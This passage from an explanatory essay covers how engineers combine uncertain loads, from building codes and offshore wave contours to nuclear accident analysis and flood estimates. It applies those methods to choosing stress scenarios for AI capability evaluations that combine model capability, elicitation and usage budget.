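The plan's worst case also changed as the evidence improved. The first version allowed for a rise of up to 4.2 metres in the estuary's extreme water levels by 2100, and later research reduced this to 2.7 metres. Both figures combined a higher average sea level with larger storm surges.

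## How engineers set limits for combined loads

The Thames planners can raise a wall later if the sea rises faster than they expect, but the designer of an ordinary building has to get the strength right at the start, because the roof must hold in the first heavy snow. People, snow and wind will also load the same column in more combinations than anyone could list. Building codes handle this with rules that a designer can apply by hand.

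Suppose a column in a low office building carries forces from people and furniture, from snow on the roof and from wind. On an ordinary day these are 20, 5 and 5 kilonewtons (kN). Over the building's fifty-year life, their highest values are 50, 40 and 30 kN.

| Load case | Floors | Snow | Wind | Total (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at their maximum | 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 |
| Floors at their maximum, others ordinary | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
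| Snow at its maximum, others ordinary | 20 | 40 | 5 | 65 |
| Wind at its maximum, others ordinary | 20 | 5 | 30 | 55 |

A column built for 120 kN is safe but wasteful, because the load would reach 120 kN only if the fullest offices, the deepest snow and the strongest gust in fifty years coincided. A column built for only the largest single load, 50 kN, is unsafe. On the day of the deepest snow, the offices would still have people in them, and the combined load would exceed 50 kN.

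In 1970 the engineer Carl Turkstra proposed a rule between these extremes. The designer sets each load in turn to its lifetime maximum and the others to ordinary values, then keeps the worst total, here 65 kN, so $n$ loads require only $n$ cases. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007) explains that the American code for highway bridges follows this rule because two loads are extremely unlikely to reach their maximums together. Pystra's *Load Combinations*, part of the manual for a program that calculates failure probabilities, also describes setting one load to its maximum in each case as the default.

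The argument holds for unrelated loads that peak briefly. If two such loads each peak on a single day in fifty years, the chance that they peak on the same day is about 1 in 18,000. But one winter storm can bring both wind and snow, and then the two loads may well peak on the same day.

### Peaks that no single load produces

Turkstra's rule can also fail when the loads are independent. Write $X_j(t)$ for load $j$ at time $t$, and $t_i$ for the moment when load $i$ reaches its lifetime maximum. Then

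$$\max_t \sum_j X_j(t) \;\ge\; \max_i \sum_j X_j(t_i).$$

The left side is the highest total at any moment. The right side is the highest total at the few moments when one of the loads peaks, so it can be lower but never higher. In the office building, there might be an afternoon with 35 kN from the floors, 28 kN from snow and 15 kN from wind. Each load is well below its maximum, but the total is 78 kN, which is more than the 65 kN the rule gave.

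The size of the shortfall depends on how the loads vary. Suppose two independent loads each take a new value once a year, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN. Over fifty years, the highest value of either load averages about 145 kN, so Turkstra's rule gives 145 + 100 = 245 kN. The sum of the two loads has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 20 \approx 28$ kN, and its highest value averages about 264 kN. The rule is therefore 7% too low, while adding the two maxima gives 290 kN, which is 10% too high. In the year when the sum is highest, both loads are typically about 32 kN above their means, which is high but below their individual fifty-year maxima. The shortfall almost disappears for loads that are absent most of the time, such as earthquakes and severe gales.

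*Combination of Various Load Processes* (1981) presents a method that works on the total itself. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be how many times a year load $i$ rises through the level $x$, and let $f_i(x)$ be the probability density of load $i$ at an arbitrary moment. For two independent loads, the total rises through the level $a$ at a yearly rate of

$$\nu(a) \le \int \nu_1(x)\, f_2(a-x)\, dx + \int \nu_2(x)\, f_1(a-x)\, dx.$$

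Each integral counts the occasions when one load is rising and the other supplies the remaining $a - x$. Peaks made of two moderately high loads therefore count too, and the result is an upper bound. The method needs the full distribution of each load and how often it crosses every level. Few designers have that information for an office block, but a code-writing committee can do the calculations once and publish the results as simple factors.

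### Partial factors and combination factors

The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, use two kinds of factor. A designer starts from a characteristic value for each load, which for wind and snow is a level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. A partial factor $\gamma$ raises that value, to allow for heavier loads than expected and for errors in the calculation. A combination factor $\psi_0$ lowers every variable load except the leading one. As Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* sets out, the basic expression is

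$$E_d = \sum_j \gamma_{G,j} G_{k,j} + \gamma_{Q,1} Q_{k,1} + \sum_{i>1} \gamma_{Q,i}\, \psi_{0,i}\, Q_{k,i},$$

where $G_k$ stands for permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and $Q_k$ for variable ones. For checks of strength, the recommended partial factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones. The recommended combination factors are 0.7 for office floors, 0.6 for wind and 0.5 for snow in most of lowland Europe, though each country can set its own values.

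Suppose the column also carries 100 kN of permanent load, and treat the earlier maxima as characteristic values. With snow leading, the design force is

$$1.35 \times 100 + 1.5 \times (40 + 0.7 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 30) = 274.5 \text{ kN}.$$

The design load is 267 kN with the floors leading and 262.5 kN with wind leading, so the case with snow leading governs the design. Taking all three variable loads at full value would require 315 kN. The Eurocode follows the pattern of Turkstra's rule, but its accompanying loads are well above ordinary values. Before the factor of 1.5, the snow case includes 93 kN of variable load, which is enough for the 78 kN afternoon that the simple rule did not cover.

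An alternative is to add up all the loads at full value and multiply the sum by a single reduction factor. Turkstra (1980) compared the two approaches across many ratios of one load's effect to another's and preferred a leading load with reduced companion loads. One reason is that the single factor is meant for several loads that are unlikely to peak together, so it would wrongly reduce the snow load on a column that carries almost nothing else.

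Even within one standard, the choice of expression changes the margin. The Eurocode also permits a pair of expressions, and the designer uses whichever is more demanding. One applies combination factors to all the variable loads, including the leading one. The other leaves the leading load unreduced but multiplies the permanent load's factor by 0.85. For the same column, the pair requires only 254 kN. The foreword to *Discussion on the rules for combination of actions in EN 1990* (Boucart and de Chefdebien, 2004) cites a Nordic report which found that the expressions give quite different reliability, depending on how much of the total load is variable, and a British study which concluded that all of them still reach the target with suitable factors. The foreword comes from the cement industry, whose heavy structures benefit from a lower factor on permanent load. The factors may change again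 as Europe moves to a second generation of these standards, for which the Joint Research Centre's *Eurocode Basis Structural Design* lists workshops and training.

Haver notes in *Reasons for Focusing More on Prediction of the Very Extreme Sea States* that characteristic loads typically have a yearly chance of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 100, and that the records behind them cover 10 to 50 years. Multiplying such a load by one of these fixed factors gives enough safety only if much rarer loads, which nobody has recorded, follow the same statistical pattern. Loads on an offshore platform can depart from that pattern. As long as the waves pass below the deck, the force on the legs grows steadily with wave height, but a slightly higher wave strikes the deck and the force jumps. Norwegian offshore rules therefore add a check against a load with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, usually without any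 further factor on the load.

### Drawing a curve through the severe sea states

Wave height and period depend on the same storm, so the maximum of each taken separately is a poor guide to severe waves. The highest waves also aren't always the most dangerous, because somewhat lower waves that match a floating platform's natural period can move it more. The designer therefore needs to check a set of severe combinations of height and period.

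Winterstein and colleagues proposed environmental contours for this purpose in 1993. *Estimating Design Loads for Floating Structures Using Environmental Contours* (Liao, Zhao and Dong, 2022) sets out the procedure. The engineer divides time into blocks, usually of three hours, and describes the sea in each block by its significant wave height $H$ (roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves) and a typical wave period $T$. The engineer then uses measurements to estimate how $H$ is distributed and how $T$ is distributed for each value of $H$.

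The next step converts both quantities to a common scale, on which each follows a standard bell curve and the two are independent:

$$u_1 = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_H(h)\big), \qquad u_2 = \Phi^{-1}\big(F_{T|H}(t \mid h)\big).$$

Here $F_H(h)$ is the probability that the wave height is at most $h$, $F_{T|H}$ is the corresponding probability for the period given that height, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a wave height that 2.3% of sea states exceed becomes $u_1 = 2$.

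The engineer then chooses how rare the design conditions should be. Fifty years contain $50 \times 365.25 \times 8 = 146{,}100$ blocks of three hours, so an event expected once in that time has a probability per block of

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{146{,}100} \approx 6.84 \times 10^{-6}.$$

On the standard bell curve, the point exceeded with this probability is

$$\beta = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) \approx 4.35.$$

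The contour is the circle $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = \beta^2$. The engineer converts points on the circle back into wave heights and periods, which gives a closed curve. The point $u_1 = 4.35$, $u_2 = 0$ becomes the fifty-year wave height with the median period for that height. At 45 degrees, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both 3.08. That point combines a wave height exceeded in about one sea state in 950, or roughly three times a year, with a period equally unusual for that height. The curve therefore includes combinations of two moderately extreme values, which Turkstra's rule leaves out.

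Finally, the engineer simulates the structure at several points along the curve and designs for the largest response. This takes a few simulations instead of thousands, and engineers can reuse the curve for any structure at that location.

The response varies randomly even within one sea state, because an unusually severe wave may arrive at any time. The basic method uses the median response, and engineers usually correct for the variation by using a higher percentile or enlarging the contour. Liao and colleagues instead add the response as a third variable, which is more accurate but takes much more computing time.

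### The shape of the failure region

The contour's fifty-year label depends on the assumption that the failure region, the set of sea states in which the structure fails, is convex on the transformed scale. A straight line between any two points in a convex region stays inside it.

If the failure region is convex and lies entirely outside the circle, a straight line at least $\beta$ from the centre separates the two. Because the bell curve is the same in every direction, the probability of a point beyond that line is at most $1 - \Phi(\beta) = \alpha$. A structure that survives everything inside the contour then fails in at most one block in 146,100. But if the failure region curves around the circle, parts of it lie on the near side of any such line, and the probability of failure can exceed $\alpha$.

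A sea state outside the fifty-year contour should occur about once in four and a half years, not once in fifty. The probability of landing anywhere outside the circle is $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, about $7.8 \times 10^{-5}$, which is eleven times $\alpha$. Most of these sea states do no harm to a structure with a convex failure region, because they lie in directions where the structure isn't weak.

Chai and Leira, in *Environmental Contours based on Inverse SORM*, proposed a larger circle that doesn't depend on the shape of the failure region. They set the radius so that the total probability outside the circle is $\alpha$, which for two variables gives $\beta_S = \sqrt{-2 \ln \alpha} \approx 4.88$. Even a structure that failed everywhere outside this circle would meet the target.

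Mackay and Haselsteiner (2020), in *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours*, calculated what this protection costs. They compared both contours with the true fifty-year response for two invented structures in the same sea:

| Structure | True response | Winterstein contour | Chai and Leira contour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to one wave period | 14.53 | 14.51 | 18.23 |
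| Sensitive to two wave periods | 17.00 | 16.57 | 20.47 |

The Winterstein contour is almost exact for the structure with one sensitive period. For the structure with two, the failure region is not convex and the contour gives a response 2.5% too low, so a structure built exactly to that figure would fail 64% more often than intended. The larger contour is safe in both cases but overestimates the response by 20% or more. It also becomes more conservative with each added variable. With two variables, a fifty-year contour of the larger kind reaches single-variable values that occur once in 635 years, and with four variables, once in 10,950 years.

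With real data, the engineer also has to estimate the distribution of the waves. In *Estimating Metocean Environments Associated with Extreme Structural Response to Demonstrate the Dangers*, Speers, Randell and colleagues (2024) used 2,462 North Sea storms from 1979 to 2013, described by wave height and steepness. They fitted 72 statistical models, drew thousand-year contours from the best ones, and compared the three best-fitting contours with a full simulation of three simple columns. One column was uniform, one caught extra force just above the water, and one near the sea bed.

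The contour from the best-fitting model was on the safe side for the first two columns but not for the third, which was vulnerable to high waves of low steepness. Only the contour from the third-best model was on the safe side for all three, so a close fit to the storm data didn't guarantee a safe design. Speers and colleagues recommend simulating the structure's response across the whole range of sea states, or at least adjusting the contour for each type of structure. They accept that contours take less effort and need no knowledge of the structure. Their columns were much simpler than real platforms, but because the method can fail even on a simple column, it is worth checking before engineers trust it on a more complicated structure.

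Haselsteiner, Frieling and Mackay (2022) point out that the international standard for offshore wind turbines requires contours even though turbines violate the convexity assumption. A turbine's controller turns the blades to reduce the force on them in strong wind, so some loads peak at a moderate wind speed, and a designer who checked only the strongest wind would miss those peaks.

### Pessimistic and realistic accident analysis

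Contours need plenty of data on storms. Nuclear engineers have very little data on serious accidents, so they work from a list of design-basis accidents, which a plant must be able to survive. In one, a large cooling pipe breaks, and emergency pumps have to flood the reactor core before the metal tubes that hold the fuel overheat. United States rules limit the temperature of that metal to 1,204 °C.

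In a bounding analysis, engineers give the uncertain inputs deliberately unfavourable values. Appendix K of the US reactor licensing regulations, issued in 1974, prescribes many of these values. Engineers assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate, and that the most damaging single equipment failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling. If the calculated temperature still stays below the limit, the real one should too. This reasoning requires no probabilities, but it holds only if every chosen value is unfavourable for the result in question.

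The alternative, best estimate plus uncertainty, uses the most realistic model available and varies the inputs over their plausible ranges. The analyst then compares a high percentile of the results with the limit. A statistical result known as Wilks' formula gives the number of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^n$. To be 95% confident that at least one run exceeds it, the analyst needs

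$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95,$$

which first holds at $n = 59$. If the highest temperature in 59 runs is below the limit, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, so adding a tenth or a fiftieth costs no extra runs. But the statement covers only the variation the analyst put in. It holds for the real plant only if the model includes the right physics and the ranges for the inputs are realistic.

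In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began allowing this realistic approach, while keeping the older Appendix K methods as an option. Years of experiments had shown that the older methods were highly conservative and that real temperatures would be much lower than calculated. This extra conservatism restricted how operators could run their reactors, with little apparent gain in safety. Analysts who use the realistic approach must show a high probability of staying within the limits, and the commission accepts 95% in its guidance.

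Pessimistic assumptions can also hide a failure. After a pipe break, steam raises the pressure in the containment, the strong building around the reactor. An analyst who wants to know whether the building will hold should assume a high pressure. But high pressure also helps cool the core, because it helps emergency water rise through the fuel. An analyst who used the same high pressure in the cooling calculation could therefore miss an overheating core. For this reason, Appendix K forbids analysts to overestimate containment pressure when they calculate cooling. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to deterministic safety analysis warns more generally that conservative assumptions can lead analysts to predict the wrong sequence of events or unrealistic timing. Operators who trained on such a calculation might prepare for an accident that would unfold differently.

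### The stress tests after Fukushima

Both kinds of analysis start from a chosen list of accidents. In March 2011, the tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant exceeded anything on that plant's list. The owner had estimated the highest tsunami at about 3 metres in the 1960s and 5.7 metres in 2002. A trial calculation in 2008 gave 15.7 metres, but the owner didn't strengthen the plant's defences in response. The wave reached roughly 14 to 15 metres, and most of the site was 10 metres above the sea. It flooded the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

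Within weeks, the European Council, which brings together the heads of EU governments, called for "stress tests" of all the EU's nuclear plants. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group specified the tests, which covered earthquakes, floods, loss of electrical power, loss of cooling water and the management of severe accidents. Operators had to look beyond the design basis. They increased the severity of an earthquake or flood until the plant lost a safety function, such as cooling the fuel, and they assumed the loss of one line of defence after another, however unlikely that was. If $s_d$ is the severity the plant was designed for and $s_f$ the severity at which the function fails, the margin is

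$$M = s_f - s_d.$$

They also had to look for cliff-edge effects, where a small increase in severity causes a large loss. The regulators' examples were water overtopping a dike and batteries running out during a long power failure. Suppose a plant is designed for a flood of 6 metres and has a dike 6.5 metres high, with generators behind it at ground level. The plant would pass a test at 6.4 metres, but at 6.6 metres water would pour in and the generators would fail. Raising the flood level in steps would show that the margin above the design flood is half a metre and that the dike is the weak point, so the operator might move the generators uphill or make their building watertight.

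This method needs no probability for the flood and no complete list of accidents, because different causes can lead to the same loss of power. But a margin in metres doesn't show how safe a plant is. A flood half a metre higher than the one expected once in 10,000 years might be expected once in a million years on one coast and once in 20,000 on another. The 2012 peer review found that countries assessed their margins in different ways and often had trouble locating the cliff edges. It recommended common European guidance on natural hazards and a fresh review of each plant at least every ten years.

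### Floods beyond the estimated maximum

Dam engineers have tried to avoid choosing a probability. If a dam's collapse would kill many people, they often design its spillway, the channel that releases excess water, for the probable maximum flood. This is the flood that would follow the greatest rainfall thought physically possible on ground already soaked or covered in melting snow. A dam that can pass the true maximum flood should be safe from any flood.

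However, engineers have to estimate that maximum from storms they know about. In the usual method, they take the largest recorded storms in a region, place them over the dam's catchment and scale up the rain to match the wettest air that could occur there:

$$P_{\max} = P_{\text{storm}} \times \frac{W_{\max}}{W_{\text{storm}}},$$

where $W$ is the amount of water vapour in the column of air. A storm that dropped 400 millimetres from air holding 50 millimetres of water, in a place where the air could hold 70, gives a maximum of 560 millimetres. Every input can change. A larger storm next year would replace the old one in the formula, and air can hold about 7% more water for each degree of warming, which by itself would raise the estimate to about 600 millimetres. Estimates can also fall, as London's worst case for water levels did.

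An estimate of probable maximum precipitation depends on how long people have kept rainfall records and how they adjust them, although the word "maximum" suggests a limit set by nature. In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies recommended changing the definition from the greatest rainfall physically possible to a depth with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a stated climate. Under that definition, a dam's owner has to say how likely a larger storm is and revise the estimate when the climate changes.

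## Selecting a scenario that covers many combinations

Dam engineers design for one quantity, the size of the flood, while AI evaluators must consider capability, elicitation and deployment exposure together and know how much more of one makes up for less of another. The closest precedent is climate science, where researchers use one high-warming pathway to represent several combinations of causes.

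### What carries over from climate science

In the climate analogy, model capability corresponds to emissions, elicitation to the strength of feedbacks, and deployment exposure to time. A moderate model can do as much harm as a strong one if its users are better at elicitation or have longer to work with it. A test condition that looks far-fetched can therefore still be worth running, just as a forcing of 8.5 W/m² is more likely than the emissions originally paired with it.

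Elicitation differs from climate feedbacks because people choose how to elicit a model, and research keeps giving them better methods. Physics determines how much carbon thawing permafrost will release, whatever anyone publishes about it, and scientists can spend decades narrowing their estimate.

Elicitation also varies between users, whereas feedback strength has a single value for the whole planet. A planner might accept a 1% chance that the feedbacks are dangerously strong. But if 1% of users can make a model dangerous and a thousand people try, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The range for elicitation should therefore describe the most skilled user the evaluator is worried about, not a typical one.

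An evaluator can improve elicitation by hiring more skilled people and building a better scaffold, whereas a climate scientist can't strengthen the Earth's feedbacks to see what happens. Capability is harder to control. Modellers can enter any concentration of CO2 into a climate model, but an evaluator who wants to test a stronger AI model needs to have one. If none exists, the evaluator has to compensate with better elicitation or more tokens. Exposure, unlike time, can also stop, because a developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can end its use.

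### The combinations that one test covers

A tested scenario $s = (c^*, e^*, x^*)$ covers every combination for which $h(c, e, x) \le h(s)$, where $h$ again measures how bad the outcome is. If the outcome in the test stays below the threshold, so does the outcome of every combination the scenario covers. If the outcome reaches the threshold, so will that of every combination at least as severe as $s$, but the evaluator learns little about the milder ones.

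Suppose a user has a model that is weaker than the tested one by $\Delta c$ but is better at elicitation than the testers by $\Delta e$, with the same exposure. For small differences, the test covers this user if

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial e}\,\Delta e \;\le\; \frac{\partial h}{\partial c}\,\Delta c.$$

The left side is the gain from the extra skill, and the right side is the loss from using a weaker model. The two derivatives are the rates at which the outcome improves with elicitation and with capability, and their ratio gives how much of one is needed to offset a small loss of the other.

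The arithmetic is simpler if the evaluator measures all three drivers by how much they lengthen the time horizon, and counts in doublings. The total is then

$$h = c + e + x.$$

A test with one extra doubling from capability, two from elicitation and two from exposure has a total of five. It covers a user with no extra doublings from capability, three from elicitation and two from exposure, because that total is also five. It would not cover the same user with four doublings from elicitation, because the total would be six.

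Adding the doublings assumes that each driver contributes the same amount regardless of the others. If a stronger model gets a quarter more out of extra tokens, the two exposure doublings in the test become two and a half. The test total is then 5.5, which covers the weaker model with half a doubling to spare. Testing the weaker model at 5 would not have covered the stronger one at 5.5. An evaluator who can get the stronger model should therefore test it instead of imitating it with more elicitation. However, Liu (2026) proves in *LLM Capability Limits* that a system with higher ultimate capability can do worse than its predecessor at the same budget, so the stronger model isn't guaranteed to cover the weaker one.

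### Harm, ranges and a common scale

An evaluator can select a scenario in seven steps:

1. Fix the harmful outcome and the threshold.
2. Set a range for each driver and record the evidence for it.
3. Choose a common scale.
4. Find the mildest combinations that reach the threshold.
5. Choose one scenario for each distinct route to harm.
6. Test neighbouring points.
7. State what the result covers and until when.

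"Cyber harm" is too broad to test. "A small criminal group breaks into a company network without expert help" is better because it specifies the actor, the action and what counts as success. The threshold also needs a success rate. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%. That is true for a business that depends on the model, but an attacker can keep trying, so a threshold for misuse should usually be set at a low success rate.

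The range for capability can come from repeated tests and from differences between versions of the model. The best evidence for elicitation is the gain that earlier teams achieved on the same kind of task with resources like the stated actor's. An estimate of exposure can start from the actor's budget. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so a million dollars would buy about 6,000 attempts at that price.

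Hardware limits total AI use. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory in chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. No single attacker will control more than a small part of that memory, so these figures are useful only as an upper limit on how many agents an attacker could run.

The ranges also depend on how far ahead the evaluator is looking. In the climate ensemble, Sarofim and colleagues found that uncertainty about the climate's response contributes most to the spread in forcing over the next few decades, and that uncertainty about emissions becomes the largest contributor by mid-century. Similarly, the main uncertainty about a newly released AI model may be whether the testers elicited it well, but after two years it may be what the model's users have since learned to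 do.

Money is an obvious common scale, since a better model or scaffold can often reach the same score for less. METR treats the score as a function $s(y)$ of spending $y$. If a new model needs only a fraction $1/r$ of the old model's spending at every score, then

$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = s_{\text{old}}(r y),$$

and $r$ is the exchange rate between capability and money. METR doubts that this holds in general, because newer models reach some scores that were almost impossible for older ones at any price. The exchange rate would then be infinite for the abilities that a safety evaluator cares about most. METR also recommends counting every cost, such as the experiments a model runs, and not just its tokens.

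The time horizon avoids the infinite exchange rate by expressing each result as a length of human work, but evaluators can't measure horizons longer than their longest tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, a token budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long. If the relation is steady across that range, tripling the tokens roughly doubles the horizon, and using ten times as many roughly quadruples it.

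### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has measured a model's time horizon at 4 hours under ordinary conditions, and the developer has set the threshold at 128 hours, five doublings higher. The evaluator wants to know what the model might do when other people use it over the next year.

The capability measurement could be wrong in either direction, so its error has a mean of 0. Better elicitation and greater exposure should each add one doubling on average. All three quantities follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and for the moment they are independent. Their sum has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so its 95th percentile is

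$$2 + 1.645 \times 1.73 \approx 4.85 \text{ doublings},$$

or $4 \times 2^{4.85} \approx 115$ hours. The table compares this with several scenarios the evaluator might choose. The final column repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of drivers.

| Scenario | Capability, elicitation, exposure | Total | Time horizon | Chance of exceeding it | With correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
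| Capability at its 95th percentile, nothing else added | +1.65, 0, 0 | 1.65 | 12.5 hours | 58% | 56% |
| All three at their means | 0, +1, +1 | 2 | 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| Capability at its 95th percentile, others at their means | +1.65, +1, +1 | 3.65 | 50 hours | 17% | 25% |
| 95th percentile of the sum | any that total 4.85 | 4.85 | 115 hours | 5% | 12% |
| Each driver one standard deviation above its mean | +1, +2, +2 | 5 | 128 hours | 4% | 11% |
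| All three at their own 95th percentiles | +1.65, +2.65, +2.65 | 6.93 | 490 hours | 0.2% | 2% |

Stressing capability alone gives the weakest test in the table. At 12.5 hours, this scenario is milder than the expected outcome, because ordinary users will probably improve the elicitation and spend more tokens. An evaluator who tests an unusually strong model with the usual scaffold and budget might therefore wrongly believe that the result is cautious.

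Setting every driver to its own 95th percentile makes the total too high. That total would be the 95th percentile of the sum only if the three drivers always rose and fell together. If they are independent, the chance of exceeding it is about one in 450. Setting one driver to its 95th percentile and leaving the others at their means, as in Turkstra's rule for loads, gives 50 hours, which 17% of outcomes exceed.

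Many combinations add up to the five doublings that reach the threshold, and the mildest is the one with the least unusual values. In this case that is +1, +2, +2, which puts each driver one standard deviation above its mean. Under the bell curves, values near that point are 2.7 times as likely as values near 0, +3, +2, and 20 times as likely as values near 0, +1, +4, where only exposure is above its mean. An engineer's contour uses the same measure of distance to identify severe combinations.

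Each value in this scenario looks modest, since its driver has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. The chance that all three drivers exceed their values is only 0.4%. But the total can pass five in many other ways, such as 0, +3 and +2.5, so the chance of exceeding the scenario's total is ten times as large.

The test requires a model that measures 8 hours under ordinary conditions, elicitation that quadruples that, and eight to ten times the usual tokens. Without an 8-hour model, the evaluator could keep the 4-hour one and make up the missing doubling elsewhere, for example by increasing exposure to 25 to 33 times the usual tokens. The sum predicts that any of these tests will land right at the threshold, and running one checks that prediction.

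### Why the drivers tend to rise together

Positive correlation between the drivers makes the total more likely to exceed the five-doubling scenario. If each pair of drivers has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the sum becomes $\sqrt{3 + 6\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is 2.45 instead of 1.73, and the chance of exceeding the scenario rises from 4% to 11%. To bring that chance back to 4%, the evaluator would have to test at 6.2 doublings, or about 300 hours.

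There are good reasons to expect positive correlation. Newer models often gain more from large token budgets, so a model that is more capable than its test suggested will probably gain more from extra tokens too. The same investment also pays for better models, better scaffolds and more chips, so if one of these advances faster than expected in a given year, the others probably will too. A capable model can also help its users write the next scaffold.

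Prices also link a model's capability to how much it is used. Efficiency improvements let a developer sell a stronger model for the same money, and buyers respond by using more of it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributed this to companies running more AI agents instead of saving the money. Criminals may behave differently from companies, but lower prices also give them an incentive to make more attempts.

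Some links are negative. A developer that trains a model heavily for programming makes it more capable and leaves less for outsiders to gain through elicitation. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing power, if one occurs, would raise the price of frontier models while everyday users move to smaller ones. The strongest models would then have fewer and shorter runs. If capability and elicitation had a correlation of −0.5 and exposure were independent of both, the chance of exceeding the scenario would fall to 1.7%.

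Nobody has measured these correlations well enough to give a number, but an evaluator can calculate the result for several plausible values, as in the table's last two columns. Zero is the wrong default when the same wave of research and investment drives all three quantities, even though assuming zero simplifies the arithmetic.

### Routes to harm, neighbouring tests and the final claim

One scenario is enough only if a single function $h$ describes every way of causing the harm. A skilled group might use the strongest available model for a few very long runs against one well-defended company, while thousands of amateurs might each run a cheap open-weight model for a few minutes against any small business they can find. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at small budgets about people with fewer resources. We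 learn little about the amateurs by testing the skilled group. Similarly, an offshore structure that is sensitive to two wave periods can fail in a sea that would seem safe if we considered only one of them.

Dividing the problem too finely would bring back the 125 combinations that made full testing impractical. A route probably needs its own scenario if a different safeguard would stop it. For instance, better network monitoring might catch the long intrusion but wouldn't protect small businesses that have no monitoring. Two groups that use the same kind of attack and differ only in budget can share a scenario set at the larger budget.

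Each scenario still depends on the exchange rates between drivers, which the evaluator can check by testing neighbouring scenarios. Each neighbour moves one doubling from one driver to another, so three drivers give six neighbours. If the exchange rates are right, all six results should be close to the central one. With 71 cyber tasks and five runs of each, testing the central scenario and its six neighbours takes 2,485 runs, compared with 44,375 for the full grid.

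If one neighbour does clearly better at the harmful task, the scenario covers less than the evaluator thought. The evaluator should then switch to that neighbour and test the combinations around it. For example, if +1, +1, +3 gives a longer time horizon than +1, +2, +2, extra tokens help more than the conversion implied, and the original scenario may not cover users with large budgets.

A doubling can also come from different sources within the same driver. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback on whether each answer was correct made a large difference, so changing the feedback would be a useful neighbouring test. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 answers per run would waste money, because McFadyen and colleagues found that the first 12 or 13 answers gave 90% of the benefit of resubmitting on that benchmark. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, the first three answers gave 90% of the benefit.

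The evaluator can then write down the claim, which in the invented example might be that, for intrusions into company networks, the model stays below a 128-hour horizon for any mixture of capability, elicitation and exposure that totals no more than five doublings. The evaluator should also give the conversion between tokens and doublings, describe the actors and the route, and state the correlation used to estimate the chance of exceeding the scenario. The claim needs an end date and some events that would end it sooner, such as the publication of a scaffold that adds more than two doublings by itself.

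### Testing today for later use

Falling prices help to set the end date. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of a difficult web programming task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first completes it. If the fastest cost reductions continue, the same task will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. An evaluator who spends $50,000 on an attempt today can therefore see what somebody with $500 might achieve in two years.

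In general, suppose the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of $r$ each year. A test at $m$ times the usual spending then stands for usual spending after

$$t = \frac{\log m}{\log r} \text{ years}.$$

If the price falls tenfold in a year, a test at ten times today's usual spending represents usual spending a year later. It can't also represent a rich user who spends ten times the usual amount next year, because that user will get what costs a hundred times the usual amount today.

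Estimates of $r$ disagree widely, partly because they measure different prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, so their figures account for newer models using more tokens. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including all models nearly halved the estimated price declines. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI tracked the price per token of reaching set scores.

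*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index from prices posted between January 2025 and July 2026. The index compares models of equal capability across the whole market, not just the cheapest. Zhu also tracks the prices of individual models that stayed on sale and cites an Epoch AI report on the cost of completing tasks since 2023.

| Estimate | Price falls each year by a factor of | When tenfold spending becomes usual spending |
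|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: tokens, at set scores | 9 to 900 | 4 to 13 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Zhu: completed tasks | about 13 | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: whole benchmarks | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: highest band of science scores | 31 | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: lowest band of science scores | 1.7 | 4.3 years |
| Zhu: tokens, at equal capability | 1.7 | 4.5 years |
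| Zhu: tokens, for the same model | 1.07 | 33 years |

An attacker needs only the cheapest model that works, so estimates based on the cheapest models are more relevant than a market-wide index. This difference in what is measured explains only part of the disagreement, because even the cheapest models above the 75th percentile of early-2025 capability in Zhu's data fell in price by a factor of only about 2.3 a year. Zhu's data also cover a later period, and the main index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds a similarly slow pace, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, though without holding performance fixed.

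Posted prices may also differ from what buyers pay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. But frontier models made up a shrinking share of their use, so some of the saving probably came from switching to cheaper models.

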